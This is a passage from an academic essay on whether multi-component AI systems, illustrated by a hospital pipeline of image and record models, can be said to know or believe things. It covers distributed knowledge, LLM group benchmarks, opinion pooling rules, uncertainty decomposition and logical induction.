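Someone could object that accounts of group knowledge do not apply to the image model and the record reader, because they are to the medical system what eyes and memory are to a person. We say that the person knows things, not that her eyes and memory form a group that knows them. Members of a group know things individually, can leave, and have lives outside the group. The epidemiologist, for example, is a member of SAGE and also the treasurer of her tennis club. Kallestrup's groups also need members who intend to act together.

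DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, makes a related argument about understanding. DuVall starts from Kenneth Boyd's view that a group understands something only if its members recognise that they share a goal none of them could reach alone. The members need not trust each other. Four pupils who rehearse a scene from *Romeo and Juliet* separately, without caring how the others are doing, still recognise that they cannot complete the assignment without each other. DuVall argues that a language model cannot recognise such a shared goal, so it can help a group only as a tool, even if it writes part of the code for the group's product.

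The argument is convincing for the image model, but less so for an agent that asks another component for a result because it has found that it cannot get the result itself. Such an agent at least acts as if it recognised its dependence, and DuVall's view that language models merely repeat what they have memorised is disputed. Many accounts of group knowledge also do not require members to recognise their dependence. In Habgood-Coote's version of the NASA case, the specialists may even have false beliefs about how many tasks the project involves.

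Even if the components are organs, a case from Hiller and Randall suggests that this need not rule out group knowledge. Officers in a police department each have some information about a missing child, and a computer collates it and works out where the child is. The computer sends a printout of the result to someone outside the department, and no officer reads it. Hiller and Randall say that the department knows where the child is, and that the printout constitutes this knowledge. The computer is not a member of the department, but it contributes to what the department knows. Kallestrup would disagree, because he allows only facts about human members to fix what a group knows. On his view, a system with no human members could not have group knowledge unless we replaced the people in his conditions with components.

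We can also apply Habgood-Coote's conditions without calling the system a group, if we replace "knows" with "carries the information". If the medical system is a single knower with organs, we can still ask whether its parts carry the pieces of an answer and whether the whole can act on that answer because of them. The revised conditions make sense for organs as well as members, but they no longer explain the whole's knowledge in terms of the parts' knowledge, which was part of the original conditions' appeal for groups of people.

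The objection has more force against summative accounts and voting. It is pointless to ask whether most of a person's organs know something, and equally pointless to take a majority vote between the image model and the record reader, which answer different questions. But each model in an ensemble could answer the question alone, so it makes sense to ask how many of them know the answer and what to do when they disagree. Agents that can each complete a task alone are also more like members of a group than like organs. The components of a pipeline are usually more like organs, so accounts that concern the division of labour are more useful for them.

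## Whether information counts when the components have not combined it

Suppose again that both detectors have their findings and neither has sent anything. If we go by the joint state of the components, the system already knows that the shadow is harmless, but on the Fragmented Knowledge account the answer must also be available for action. People who say the system already knows often argue that the components could pool their findings. We can examine this argument by working out what exchanging messages could achieve and looking at what groups of language models do when each holds part of an answer.

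### What the components could tell each other

In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer argued that distributed knowledge, as logicians define it, can violate the principle of full communication. Under this principle, if a group has distributed knowledge of φ, then φ follows logically from statements that are each known by at least one member. The medical system satisfies the principle, since the image model knows *s*, the record reader knows *r*, and *h* follows from the two.

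A model with four worlds and two agents, *a* and *b*, shows how the principle can fail:

| World | *p* | Worlds that *a* leaves open | Worlds that *b* leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | true | x₁, y₁ | x₁, y₂ |
| x₂ | true | x₂, y₂ | x₂, y₁ |
| y₁ | false | x₁, y₁ | x₂, y₁ |
| y₂ | false | x₂, y₂ | x₁, y₂ |

If the actual world is x₁, it is the only world that both agents leave open, so they have distributed knowledge of *p*. But suppose they can only make statements about *p* and about who knows what. Then nothing they can truthfully tell each other settles *p*:

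1. If we swap x₁ with x₂ and y₁ with y₂ everywhere in the table, we get the same table with its rows in a different order. So any statement of this kind has the same truth value at x₁ as at x₂, and the same at y₁ as at y₂.
2. Whatever *a* knows at x₁ is true at x₁ and y₁. By step 1, it is also true at x₂ and y₂, and therefore in all four worlds.
3. Whatever *b* knows at x₁ is true at x₁ and y₂, so by the same reasoning it is true in all four worlds too.
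4. Everything the two agents know is therefore true at y₁, where *p* is false. So *p* does not follow from it.

This can happen in a real system. Suppose one component reads last year's scan, another reads this year's, and each registers which of the hospital's two scanners took its scan. Let *p* be the statement that the same scanner took both. If the message format has a field for *p* but none for the scanner's number, neither component has anything useful to send. Adding a field for the number solves the problem, because each component can then report which scanner took its scan. So whether components can extract what they jointly "know" depends partly on what their designers allow them to express.

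### Before and after an exchange

Distributed knowledge also differs from what a group could learn by talking. One example is the statement "there is a scar, and the image model does not know that there is". The record reader knows the first half, and the image model knows the second half if we accept negative introspection. They therefore have distributed knowledge of the whole statement, but the image model can never come to know it, because the statement becomes false as soon as it learns about the scar. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) uses an example of this form to argue that distributed knowledge describes the situation before any exchange.

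They add an operator *R*, where *R*φ means that φ is true once the members of a group have shared all their information with each other. To evaluate *R*φ, we give every member the group's relation, so that each can rule out whatever any of them could rule out before. Agents outside the group know that the exchange is taking place but not what the members learn, as when people know that a committee is meeting behind closed doors.

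Ågotnes and Wáng prove that φ becomes common knowledge in the group through such an exchange if and only if the group already had distributed knowledge that φ would be true afterwards. An exchange doesn't change whether a plain fact about the patient, such as *h*, is true, so *h* becomes common knowledge if and only if the group already had distributed knowledge of *h*. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) restates that, in a language without common knowledge, we can translate every formula that contains the new operator into one that does not. An engineer can therefore use a model of the present state alone to work out what a complete exchange would achieve.

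The order of several smaller exchanges matters. If the image model and the controller first exchange all their information, and the controller and the record reader then do the same, the controller and the record reader end up with everything, but the image model still has no information about the scar. A single exchange among all three would have given it that information too.

The operator describes the result of a perfect exchange without specifying how the exchange happens or whether it is allowed. In the scanner example, it attributes knowledge of *p* to both components, although their message format cannot convey what they need. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024) distinguishes pooling what agents know from pooling all their information, shows that the results can differ, and notes that sharing may be forbidden when information is sensitive. For example, a hospital may have good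 reasons to keep the record reader from sending a patient's history to every other component. The detectors could then have distributed knowledge of *h* that nobody may lawfully turn into a report.

### Shared questions

In *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge*, Boddy (2014) ties group knowledge to what the members want to find out. She defines collective knowledge as distributed knowledge about questions the members share, where an agent's questions are the distinctions it draws between ways things could be. The members must also treat one another as sources of knowledge, so a random collection of people cannot know anything as a group. In *Group knowledge in interrogative epistemology*, Baltag, Boddy and Smets (2018) conclude that what a group can come to know typically lies between its common knowledge and its distributed knowledge.

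This rules out saying that two programs jointly know whatever follows from their combined data merely because they run on the same hospital server. But the restriction seems too severe for a system built on the division of labour. The image model distinguishes only scans with a shadow from scans without one, and the record reader distinguishes only files with a scar from files without one. They share no question, so on a strict reading they cannot have collective knowledge of *h*, however the controller uses their findings. Habgood-Coote's account handles this better because it requires the members to know parts of an answer without requiring each of them to ask the whole question.

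### When pooling evidence removes knowledge

So far, adding information could only help, but that is no longer true if components can have misleading evidence. In dos Santos Gomes (2025), *Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models*, each agent has pieces of evidence, which are sets of possible worlds and may be false. A justification is a piece of evidence, or a combination of pieces, that is consistent with any other evidence the agent has or can form by combining pieces. An agent believes whatever follows from a justification, and knows it if the justification is also true. To find what a group knows, we pool its members' evidence and apply the same definitions.

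Suppose the image model has evidence of a shadow, the record reader has evidence of a scar, and there is no evidence against either. The pair then has virtual group knowledge that the shadow is harmless. Now suppose the file contains the outdated note that the scan is clear, and the record reader treats it as evidence. The image model alone still knows *s*, but the pair does not, because the evidence for a shadow conflicts with the note. For the same reason, the pair doesn't believe that the scan is clear. This is a much better result than under distributed belief, where two components that contradict each other together believe everything.

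It also means that a group can know less than one of its members. Earlier work treated this as a defect, and dos Santos Gomes discusses two attempts to remove it. Ramírez makes individual knowledge harder to have by requiring that no evidence the agent could learn would defeat it. Fernández lets the agents pool only what they know. Under that rule, the pair would keep its knowledge of *s*, because the note is false and so is not knowledge. But the record reader cannot tell that its belief in the note is not knowledge, so it cannot hold the note back. Dos Santos Gomes accepts the loss instead. If evidence that Alice finds herself can destroy her knowledge, then evidence she gets from Bob should be able to as well.

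*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) shows that this kind of group knowledge matches what the members would know after sharing their evidence. That makes it a more realistic guide than distributed knowledge to what fallible components could achieve together. But like the resolution operator, it assumes that the sharing succeeds.

### Groups of language models with private clues

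Since 1985, social psychologists have studied groups in which this assumption fails. In a hidden-profile task, all members of a group receive some shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also receives private facts. The members can identify the right option only by combining their private facts, but they do not know which of their facts the others lack.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents must choose where to send people during an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below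 the bridge, and a second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The first two clues together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway. As with the shadow and the scar, neither clue in a pair is worth much alone.

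Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 30.1% for groups whose members held separate clues, even after discussion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% in groups but 98% with full information. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

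On 18 of the tasks, the researchers also varied how the agents exchanged information:

| Form of exchange | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Discussion in which an extra agent summarises the disclosed facts each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds in which each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason against the leading option, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
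| Each agent discloses everything it has in the first round | 93% | 98% |

The group as a whole started with the same information in every row. If we credited it with knowing whatever its members' information jointly supports, we would have to say it knew the answer equally well in the first and last rows, and we would predict its choices very badly. The last row also shows that the agents could usually reason from the clues once they had them. Ordinary discussion went wrong because the clues never came up. The weaker models tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favoured, while the stronger ones noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

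Telling the agents to communicate better helped only partly. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23% of the time after 15 rounds of discussion, and only 13% after 20. They reached 37% when a prompt told them that their information differed, and 47% when it told them to share everything. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1 from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 31%. No single style of discussion seems to suit every model.

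These percentages should not be applied to ordinary work, because the tasks are deliberately misleading. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually got wrong before discussion, when they had only their own clues. In practice, shared facts will often point towards the right answer, and ignoring private clues will then do no harm. Newer models have also surpassed all the ones mentioned here. Humans show the same weakness: groups that tried three of the tasks were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts. The experiment does establish that a group can fail to find the answer even when it has enough information, can reason from it, is working on a common question and can exchange messages.

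### Controlling the discussion

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, added a controller that manages the discussion without contributing evidence. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each possible answer. The controller combines these reports with measures of how much the last message repeated, how much new evidence it contained and how long the discussion has become. It also checks whether the group has become confident early on little evidence. Then it picks one of four interventions: challenging the leading answer, clarifying a disagreement, seeking an unshared fact, or asking an agent that has said little to contribute. For a challenge or a clarification, the next speaker is the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. For the other two, it is the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is the most likely to have an unshared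 clue.

Babu and colleagues tested 12 language models on tasks like those in HiddenBench and report that managed groups made better decisions and communicated more efficiently than groups with fixed or unstructured discussion. In some cases, the managed groups did better than agents that had all the evidence from the start. If this result holds up, having all the facts in one place is not always the best way to use them. An agent may overlook an important clue among many others but take it seriously when another agent presents it as a reason to change course.

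The controller also scores the state of the discussion, and an intervention's regret is how much worse the resulting score is than the best score available at that step. Babu and colleagues derive a threshold from the regrets measured in earlier discussions. If a proposed intervention's regret exceeds the threshold in a new discussion, the controller replaces the intervention with a better one. The method guarantees that, at each round a discussion reaches, the regret stays within the threshold with at least a chosen probability. It does not limit how often the final answer is wrong, because a discussion can score well and still end in a mistake.

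To compute a regret, the system has to try every available intervention from the same starting point and then discard all but one. Each trial includes the speaker's message and the other agents' reactions, so a short discussion may hide a lot of computation. This affects what we can say the group "knows", because the same agents might not find the answer without these trials.

### Knowing that the others know

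The agents in HiddenBench failed partly because they did not consider what the others might have left unsaid. A natural remedy would be to make them track one another's knowledge. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu, Li and Lee, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues) proposes an experiment on whether groups of language models can approximate common knowledge. The agents would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key, and unlock a door at the same moment. Some groups would chat freely, some would have to state what they believe, and some would also have to state what the others believe and acknowledge it.

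The group would count as having approximate common knowledge of a fact if it met three conditions within a short period. The agents' beliefs about the fact, and about one another's beliefs, would have to agree. The agents would have to confirm to each other that they know that the others know. And they would have to keep these beliefs unchanged for at least three turns. Song and colleagues expect the third kind of prompt to work best, but their paper contains only a design and predictions.

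In this design, all messages go into a transcript that every agent can read. On the logical account, if the agents' local states always include this transcript, its contents are common knowledge as soon as they appear, as with Halpern and Moses's shared memory. The behavioural accounts also require the models to talk and act accordingly, and the experiment would measure whether they do.

### Information that one component has and the answer lacks

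The gap can also appear when one component passes all its information to another. In many vision-language models, a visual encoder turns an image into vectors, and a language model takes these vectors as input and writes the answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu et al., 2025) compared such models with direct readouts from their visual encoders. On visual tasks such as judging depth, the complete models did considerably worse than the readouts, mainly because the language model made poor use of visual information that was still accessible inside the system.

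HiddenBench agents did well when they were given every clue, so their problem was communication. In Fu and colleagues' models, the information had reached the component that needed it but did not affect the answer enough. Drawing the system's boundary at the language model instead of the encoder does not fix this, because the language model's state also contains the information.

We should be careful, though, about concluding that the encoder knew the answer and the system did not. The encoder cannot answer a question about depth without a readout, which is a procedure that researchers add. If the readout counts as part of the knower, the comparison is between two systems that share an encoder. Otherwise, the encoder only carries the information. The finding is most useful to an engineer, who learns that she should change how the language model uses the vectors rather than buy a better encoder.

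### A document store that nobody searches

The hospital's guidelines raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the store contains a guideline, *g*, on how soon a follow-up must take place, and the system has never retrieved it. Does the system know *g*?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, just as someone with a normal memory believes it before recalling it. They argue this because Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also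 consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this is necessary for belief.

By these standards, whether the system has ever retrieved *g* matters less than how it is set up to use the store:

- If the controller searches the store before every report that recommends a follow-up, and no such report has been necessary yet, the store is like Otto's notebook. We can plausibly say that the system already believes *g*.
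- If the controller searches the store only when a doctor asks about guidelines, the system can state *g* correctly and then violate it in its own reports. It has the information for one purpose and lacks it for the other.
- If no component ever calls the search function, the store is like a notebook that Otto carries but has forgotten he owns.

Easy access is also less certain than it seems. If the guideline uses the word "opacity" and the question uses "shadow", their vectors may differ so much that the system fetches other passages and misses *g*, although it would have found *g* with a differently worded question. The language model also does not always accept what it receives, and may answer from its training instead. If past acceptance is necessary after all, most stores fail, because the hospital's staff, rather than the system, approved the guidelines.

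A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and by analogy the system would know only where to look. Clark and Chalmers reply that this extra step complicates the explanation of Otto's behaviour without improving it. Their reply is convincing for the controller that always searches, but weaker for a system that often fails to search or fetches the wrong passage, because we need the extra step to explain its mistakes.

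Liang and Wáng (2025), in *Epistemic Skills*, offer a formal way to include access. They assign every agent a set of skills and specify, for any two worlds, which skills do not help tell them apart. An agent knows what is true in all the worlds that its skills cannot distinguish from the actual one. Skills include permission to consult an archive, such as the records of the Kennedy assassination. Taken literally, this means that anyone with access to the archive knows whatever it settles, even before reading it. But Liang and Wáng also define what is knowable for an agent as what it would know after gaining further skills. For an unsearched store, it seems better to treat a successful search as the skill and to call *g* knowable until the system performs one.

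### What to state when attributing knowledge

We can now compare the accounts' verdicts on the original case, in which both detectors are reliable and have sent nothing. In one version of the system, the controller fetches both findings and applies the rule whenever a doctor asks whether the shadow is harmless. In the other, no component ever fetches them. The verdicts are about each version before anyone has asked.

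| Account | The controller would fetch the findings if asked | Nothing ever fetches them |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds, joint state | knows *h* | knows *h* |
| Possible worlds, controller's state | does not know *h* | does not know *h* |
| Algorithmic knowledge, with the whole system as the agent | knows *h*, if the procedure finishes in time | does not know *h* |
| Functional role | has the answer implicitly | has no answer that it can use |
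| Interpretation of behaviour | believes *h* for the purpose of answering the doctor | does not believe *h* |
| Lackey's account, with the controller as operative member | not justified in believing *h* | not justified in believing *h* |
| Fragmented Knowledge | knows *h*, if answering doctors is one of its tasks | does not know *h* |
| Virtual group knowledge | knows *h*, if there is no contrary evidence | knows *h*, if there is no contrary evidence |

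Four of the accounts give the same verdict in both columns, because they depend on what information the components or the controller hold at the moment. The other four give different verdicts, because they depend on what the system would do with that information. When we say that a composite system knows something, we should make clear which of these we mean by specifying the query, the communication allowed, and the computation allowed. The system knows the answer to a query, under given limits on communication and computation, if its own procedures, starting from its present state, would reliably produce the correct answer within those limits.

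For example, the first version of the medical system knows whether the shadow is harmless if we allow the doctor's question, one message from each detector and one application of the rule, but not if we allow no messages. If we allow unlimited computation, and messages that can describe every detail of a component's state, the result is close to distributed knowledge of facts about the patient. As with algorithmic knowledge, the procedures must belong to the system, so the version that never fetches the findings does not know *h*, whatever the limits are.

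The statement has to include the query because the query can itself contain information. A component that can confirm that 17 × 23 is 391 may be unable to factor 391. Similarly, a prompt that tells HiddenBench agents that their clues differ gives them information they did not have. The limits on communication should include rules as well as channels, so that a finding the record reader is not allowed to disclose does not count as available.

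People who ask whether the system knows something can usually still get a yes or a no, even though this replaces one question with many, because their purpose in asking supplies the missing details. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the report is asking what the system knows with the messages and computing time it actually uses. A privacy officer asking what an intruder could learn has to allow for many more queries, and perhaps for the intruder's own procedures. If the limits depend on the situation, they can also change with it. For example, after a ship sinks with its chart, no further query can reach the chart.

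Whether an excuse holds also depends on these limits. Suppose the system recommends an unnecessary biopsy, and its manufacturer says the system did not know about the scar. This may be true of the system as it ran, since the record reader sent no message. An investigator can reply that a single query would have retrieved the information, and ask why the manufacturer did not make the controller send it.

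## How the components' probabilities make up the system's uncertainty

A finding is either available to a system or not. Probabilities raise a further problem, because two components can address the same question and send the controller everything they have, and it may still be unclear how probable the answer is for the system as a whole.

Suppose the hospital adds a second image model and has no reason to think either model is better. For one scan, the first model gives *s* (there is a shadow) a probability of 0.85, and the second gives it 0.60. The controller still records anything above 0.80 as fact, but it must first combine the two credences into one. This requires a rule for opinion pooling, and the common rules give different results for this scan.

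### Three rules and their assumptions

According to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), the two most common rules for combining probabilities are linear and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes their geometric mean and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Another rule, multiplicative pooling, multiplies the probabilities and then rescales the products.

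For a yes-or-no question, geometric and multiplicative pooling are easiest to calculate with odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 5.67 for the first model and 1.5 for the second. With equal weights, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability of *s* | Does the controller record *s*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (0.85 + 0.60)/2 | 0.725 | no |
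| Geometric | odds of √(5.67 × 1.5) ≈ 2.92 | 0.745 | no |
| Multiplicative | odds of 5.67 × 1.5 = 8.5 | 0.895 | yes |

Linear pooling makes sense if we think one of the two models has the right probability but we cannot tell which. Our credence is then the average of their probabilities.

Geometric pooling suits models that interpret the same evidence differently. If two such models both output 0.85, the pooled probability is also 0.85, because the second model adds no new evidence.

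Multiplicative pooling treats each output as separate evidence. It assumes that once we know whether there is a shadow, one model's output doesn't help us predict the other's. Two outputs of 0.85 then give 0.970. In our example, even the less confident model's output of 0.60 raises the result above 0.85, because it still favours a shadow if both models started from an even prior.

The models may not have started from even odds. If 70% of the hospital's scans show a shadow, and both models' outputs already reflect this, an output of 0.60 is evidence against a shadow, because it is below 0.70. We then divide the product of the odds by the prior odds so that the prior counts only once. The result falls to 0.785, and the controller does not record *s*. If only 10% of the scans show a shadow, the result rises to 0.987.

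With an even prior, geometric and multiplicative pooling are two ends of one scale. Both add the models' log-odds and multiply the sum by a number *w*, which is 0.5 for geometric pooling and 1 for multiplicative pooling. The controller records *s* if *w* is above about 0.65, so whether the system treats *s* as settled depends on how independent the two outputs are as evidence. The outputs don't contain this information, because it depends on how engineers built and trained the models.

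### Properties that no rule can combine

It seems reasonable to want the same result whether new information arrives before or after pooling. Suppose the radiographer writes a note that is 1.55 times as likely if there is a shadow as if there is none. By Bayes' theorem, anyone who takes the note into account should multiply the odds of *s* by 1.55. We can pool the original probabilities and then update the result, or update the models and then pool:

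| Rule | Pool, then update | Update both models, then pool | Update one model, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.749 or 0.775, depending on the model |
| Geometric | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.784 |
| Multiplicative | 0.929 | 0.953 | 0.929 |

Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if the first two columns always agree, as they do for geometric pooling. Under linear pooling they differ slightly here, but by enough to move the result across the controller's threshold. Multiplicative pooling counts the note twice if both models received it, and correctly counts it once if only one did. Geometric pooling gives the note only half the proper weight if a single model received it.

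According to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), Franz Dietrich and Christian List show that information shared by all the sources is a reason for geometric pooling, while information that each source receives separately is a reason for multiplicative pooling. Two models that examine the same scan mostly share their information, whereas a model that reads the scan and another that reads a blood test mostly do not.

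Some rules calculate a value for each possibility from only the components' probabilities for that possibility, then rescale the values. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that any such rule that is externally Bayesian must be geometric, with weights that sum to 1.

But geometric pooling has a drawback when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the models distinguish a shadow, a smudge and a clear scan:

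| | Shadow | Smudge | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Linear pool | 0.725 | 0.09 | 0.185 |
| Geometric pool | 0.841 | 0.088 | 0.071 |

The geometric result has risen from 0.745 to 0.841, and the controller now records *s*, even though neither model has changed its probability of a shadow. The result rose because each alternative to a shadow has a low probability in at least one of the models. A pooling rule is eventwise independent if the pooled probability of a statement depends only on the components' probabilities for that statement. Linear pooling has this property, unlike geometric pooling.

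These results conflict. A rule preserves unanimity if it keeps any set of probabilities on which all the components agree. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites the theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that both preserves unanimity and is eventwise independent. Linear pooling is not externally Bayesian unless it gives one component all the weight, so no other rule can have all three properties. The conflict, which resembles the discursive dilemma for yes-or-no judgements, disappears if the system only distinguishes *s* from not-*s*, because geometric pooling then has all three properties.

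Linear pooling can also make two statements dependent when every component treats them as independent. Suppose the first model gives both *s* and *r* a probability of 0.85, the second gives both 0.60, and each treats the two as independent. Linear pooling gives each statement 0.725, so their conjunction would have a probability of 0.526 if they were still independent, but linear pooling gives it 0.541. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) shows that geometric and multiplicative pooling both preserve such independence.

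We could give up external Bayesianity, as *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) recommends when the sources have different priors. The paper proposes a weaker requirement that linear pooling meets. The note example gives this view some support. If we pool first and then update, Bayes' theorem shifts weight towards the first model, because it gave the note a higher probability. If we update both models and then average them equally, we ignore which one predicted the note better. The difference between 0.803 and 0.799 may therefore reflect information that the result of a good rule should depend on.

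A different approach is to make one participant a "supra Bayesian", which treats the others' opinions as evidence. The controller could do this by looking up earlier scans with outputs near 0.85 and 0.60 and using the proportion that turned out to show a shadow. This avoids choosing a formula in advance but requires many cases with known answers. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the full Bayesian calculation as intractable in general. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, discuss a similar proposal for agents, in which every component reports a probability distribution and a coordinating layer combines them coherently. None of the agent systems in the literature they reviewed implements it.

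### Counting the same evidence twice

The assumption of independence causes the largest errors when components share training data. In the extreme case, the second image model is a copy of the first. It also outputs 0.85, and multiplicative pooling turns the two outputs into 0.970. Five copies would give 0.9998, although the system would have no more evidence than a single model. Linear and geometric pooling would still give 0.85.

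Models that are not copies can still make the same mistakes. If the hospital trained both image models on scans from its old scanner, both may mistake the new scanner's smudges for shadows. Their agreement is then weak evidence of a shadow. Lin and colleagues explain that if votes are independent given the truth, each adds its own amount to the log-odds, but any number of perfectly correlated votes add only as much as one. The number of votes alone therefore cannot show how strong the evidence is.

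Communication creates the same problem among language models. One agent may make a confident mistake early in a discussion and the others may adopt it, so one error produces many votes. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues that examines which agent received which messages and tests whether each agent would have voted differently without them. The method discounts the votes that change to estimate how many independent opinions the group had.

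Telling agents how confident the others are can help them discount weak messages, but it may also lead them to give up correct answers. Assistants trained on human preferences sometimes do this when a user expresses doubt, and Lin and colleagues suspect that a confident message from another agent has a similar effect. Making the components' errors less alike is safer. Lin and colleagues cite work on medical questions in which a panel of specialists was better calibrated than copies of one generalist, because the specialists' errors were more independent.

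### What disagreement measures

The spread between 0.85 and 0.60 is itself informative. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability is, in bits. For a yes-or-no question it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. For an ensemble, the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus a remainder, which is the amount by which they disagree. The two image models give:

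| Part | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | *H*(0.725) | 0.849 |
| Average within the models | (*H*(0.85) + *H*(0.60))/2 | 0.790 |
| Disagreement | the difference | 0.058 |

The parts do not quite add up because of rounding. Machine-learning researchers usually interpret the models' average uncertainty as data uncertainty and the disagreement between them as model uncertainty. On this reading, nearly all of the uncertainty about the shadow comes from the scan, and better training would remove little of it.

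The decomposition distinguishes cases that have the same pooled probability. If both models output 0.5, the average is 0.5 and none of the one bit of uncertainty comes from disagreement. If one outputs 0 and the other 1, the average is still 0.5, but the entire bit comes from disagreement. The hospital should probably take a sharper scan in the first case and investigate the models in the second.

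This interpretation is correct only if the ensemble represents the range of models that the training data leave plausible. Lin and colleagues give the exact formula, which averages over all possible settings of a model's parameters, weighted by their probability given the data. Training the same network several times from different random starting points is a common approximation. Two models are a very small sample of that range, so the 0.058 is at best a rough estimate.

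A single deployed model always has a disagreement term of zero, so the formula assigns all its uncertainty to the data, even when the model has not learned enough. Two image models trained on scans from the same old scanner have nearly the same problem. Both may confidently mistake a smudge for a shadow, and their disagreement will then be close to zero even though their model uncertainty should be high.

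Components can also disagree for reasons other than gaps in training. An image model and a record reader may differ about *s* because the file contains an outdated note, and more training would not resolve this conflict between sources. Discussion can also make agents agree more without teaching them anything new about the question.

The decomposition also depends on linear pooling. Under multiplicative pooling, the system's probability is 0.895, which has an entropy of 0.485 bits. This is less than the entropy of either model's output, so the remainder would be negative. Independent evidence can make a system less uncertain than any of its components, and the decomposition has no term for this reduction.

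### Prices as credences

Pooling rules start from credences the components already have, but a betting market can produce a credence for the whole system even if the participants have none. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used this idea in *Logical Induction* (2016) to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

In their market, a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Every day, a theorem prover may add to a list of proved sentences, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell at given prices. Its running time may grow only moderately from day to day, and its orders must change continuously as prices change. The price of a share, between 0 and 1, is the market's credence in the sentence.

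The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. To apply this criterion, we value each trader's holdings as follows:

1. On each day, consider every way of assigning "true" or "false" to the sentences that fits the list of proved sentences and the rules for "not", "and" and "or".
2. Work out what the trader's holdings, minus what it paid for them, would be worth under each assignment.
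3. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and assignments, this value never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

A trader that exploits the market risks a limited sum for unlimited gains. If such a trader existed, the prices would contain a pattern of mistakes that a reasonably fast program could find.

The first step allows uncertainty about mathematics. Until the prover lists 17 × 23 = 391 or sentences that settle it, some of the assignments make it false, so its price can be below 1. These assignments are much like the impossible worlds that allow an agent to lack logical omniscience. But prices cannot stay too low across a whole series of such products, because a trader that multiplied the numbers and bought the cheap shares would make unlimited profits. Prices therefore approach 1 for any series of theorems that a fast program can write down, even if the prover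 takes much longer to reach each theorem.

When no fast program can tell which claims in a series are true, their prices settle at the frequency of true claims. For example, each claim might say that a different, extremely distant digit of pi is a 7. If the digits show no pattern that a trader could use, the price of these claims approaches 0.1, because a trader could profit from any lasting deviation. Each claim is necessarily true or necessarily false, but 0.1 is the sensible credence for anyone who cannot compute the digit.

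The price may differ from every trader's credence. One trader might buy a share at any price below 0.9, while another sells it at any price above 0.2. The price might settle at 0.6 because of how much each can spend, though neither program contains that number. The traders may have no credences at all, only rules for placing orders. The system as a whole can therefore have a credence that we cannot find by examining its parts one at a time.

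Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. On day *n*, the algorithm simulates the first *n* traders on a list of all permitted traders and limits how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders could make at most a tiny profit under any assignment of truth values. A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that such prices exist, which is why the traders' orders must vary continuously with prices.

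The search takes far too much computation to be practical. With 100 unrelated sentences, there are more than 10³⁰ assignments to check. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so the price on a particular day may be poor. A hospital could run a small market among its models and give larger budgets to those that have been right, but the guarantees would not apply, because they depend on including every permitted trader.

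### How uncertainty passes from one component to the next

In a pipeline, components mostly answer different questions, so the controller has to combine their probabilities instead of pooling them. Suppose the image model gives *s* 0.85 and the record reader gives *r* 0.90. The probability that the shadow is harmless (*h*) is the probability that *s* and *r* are both true. If they are independent, it is 0.765. Otherwise, it can be anything from 0.75 to 0.85. Lin and colleagues give the formula for two yes-or-no events with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ:

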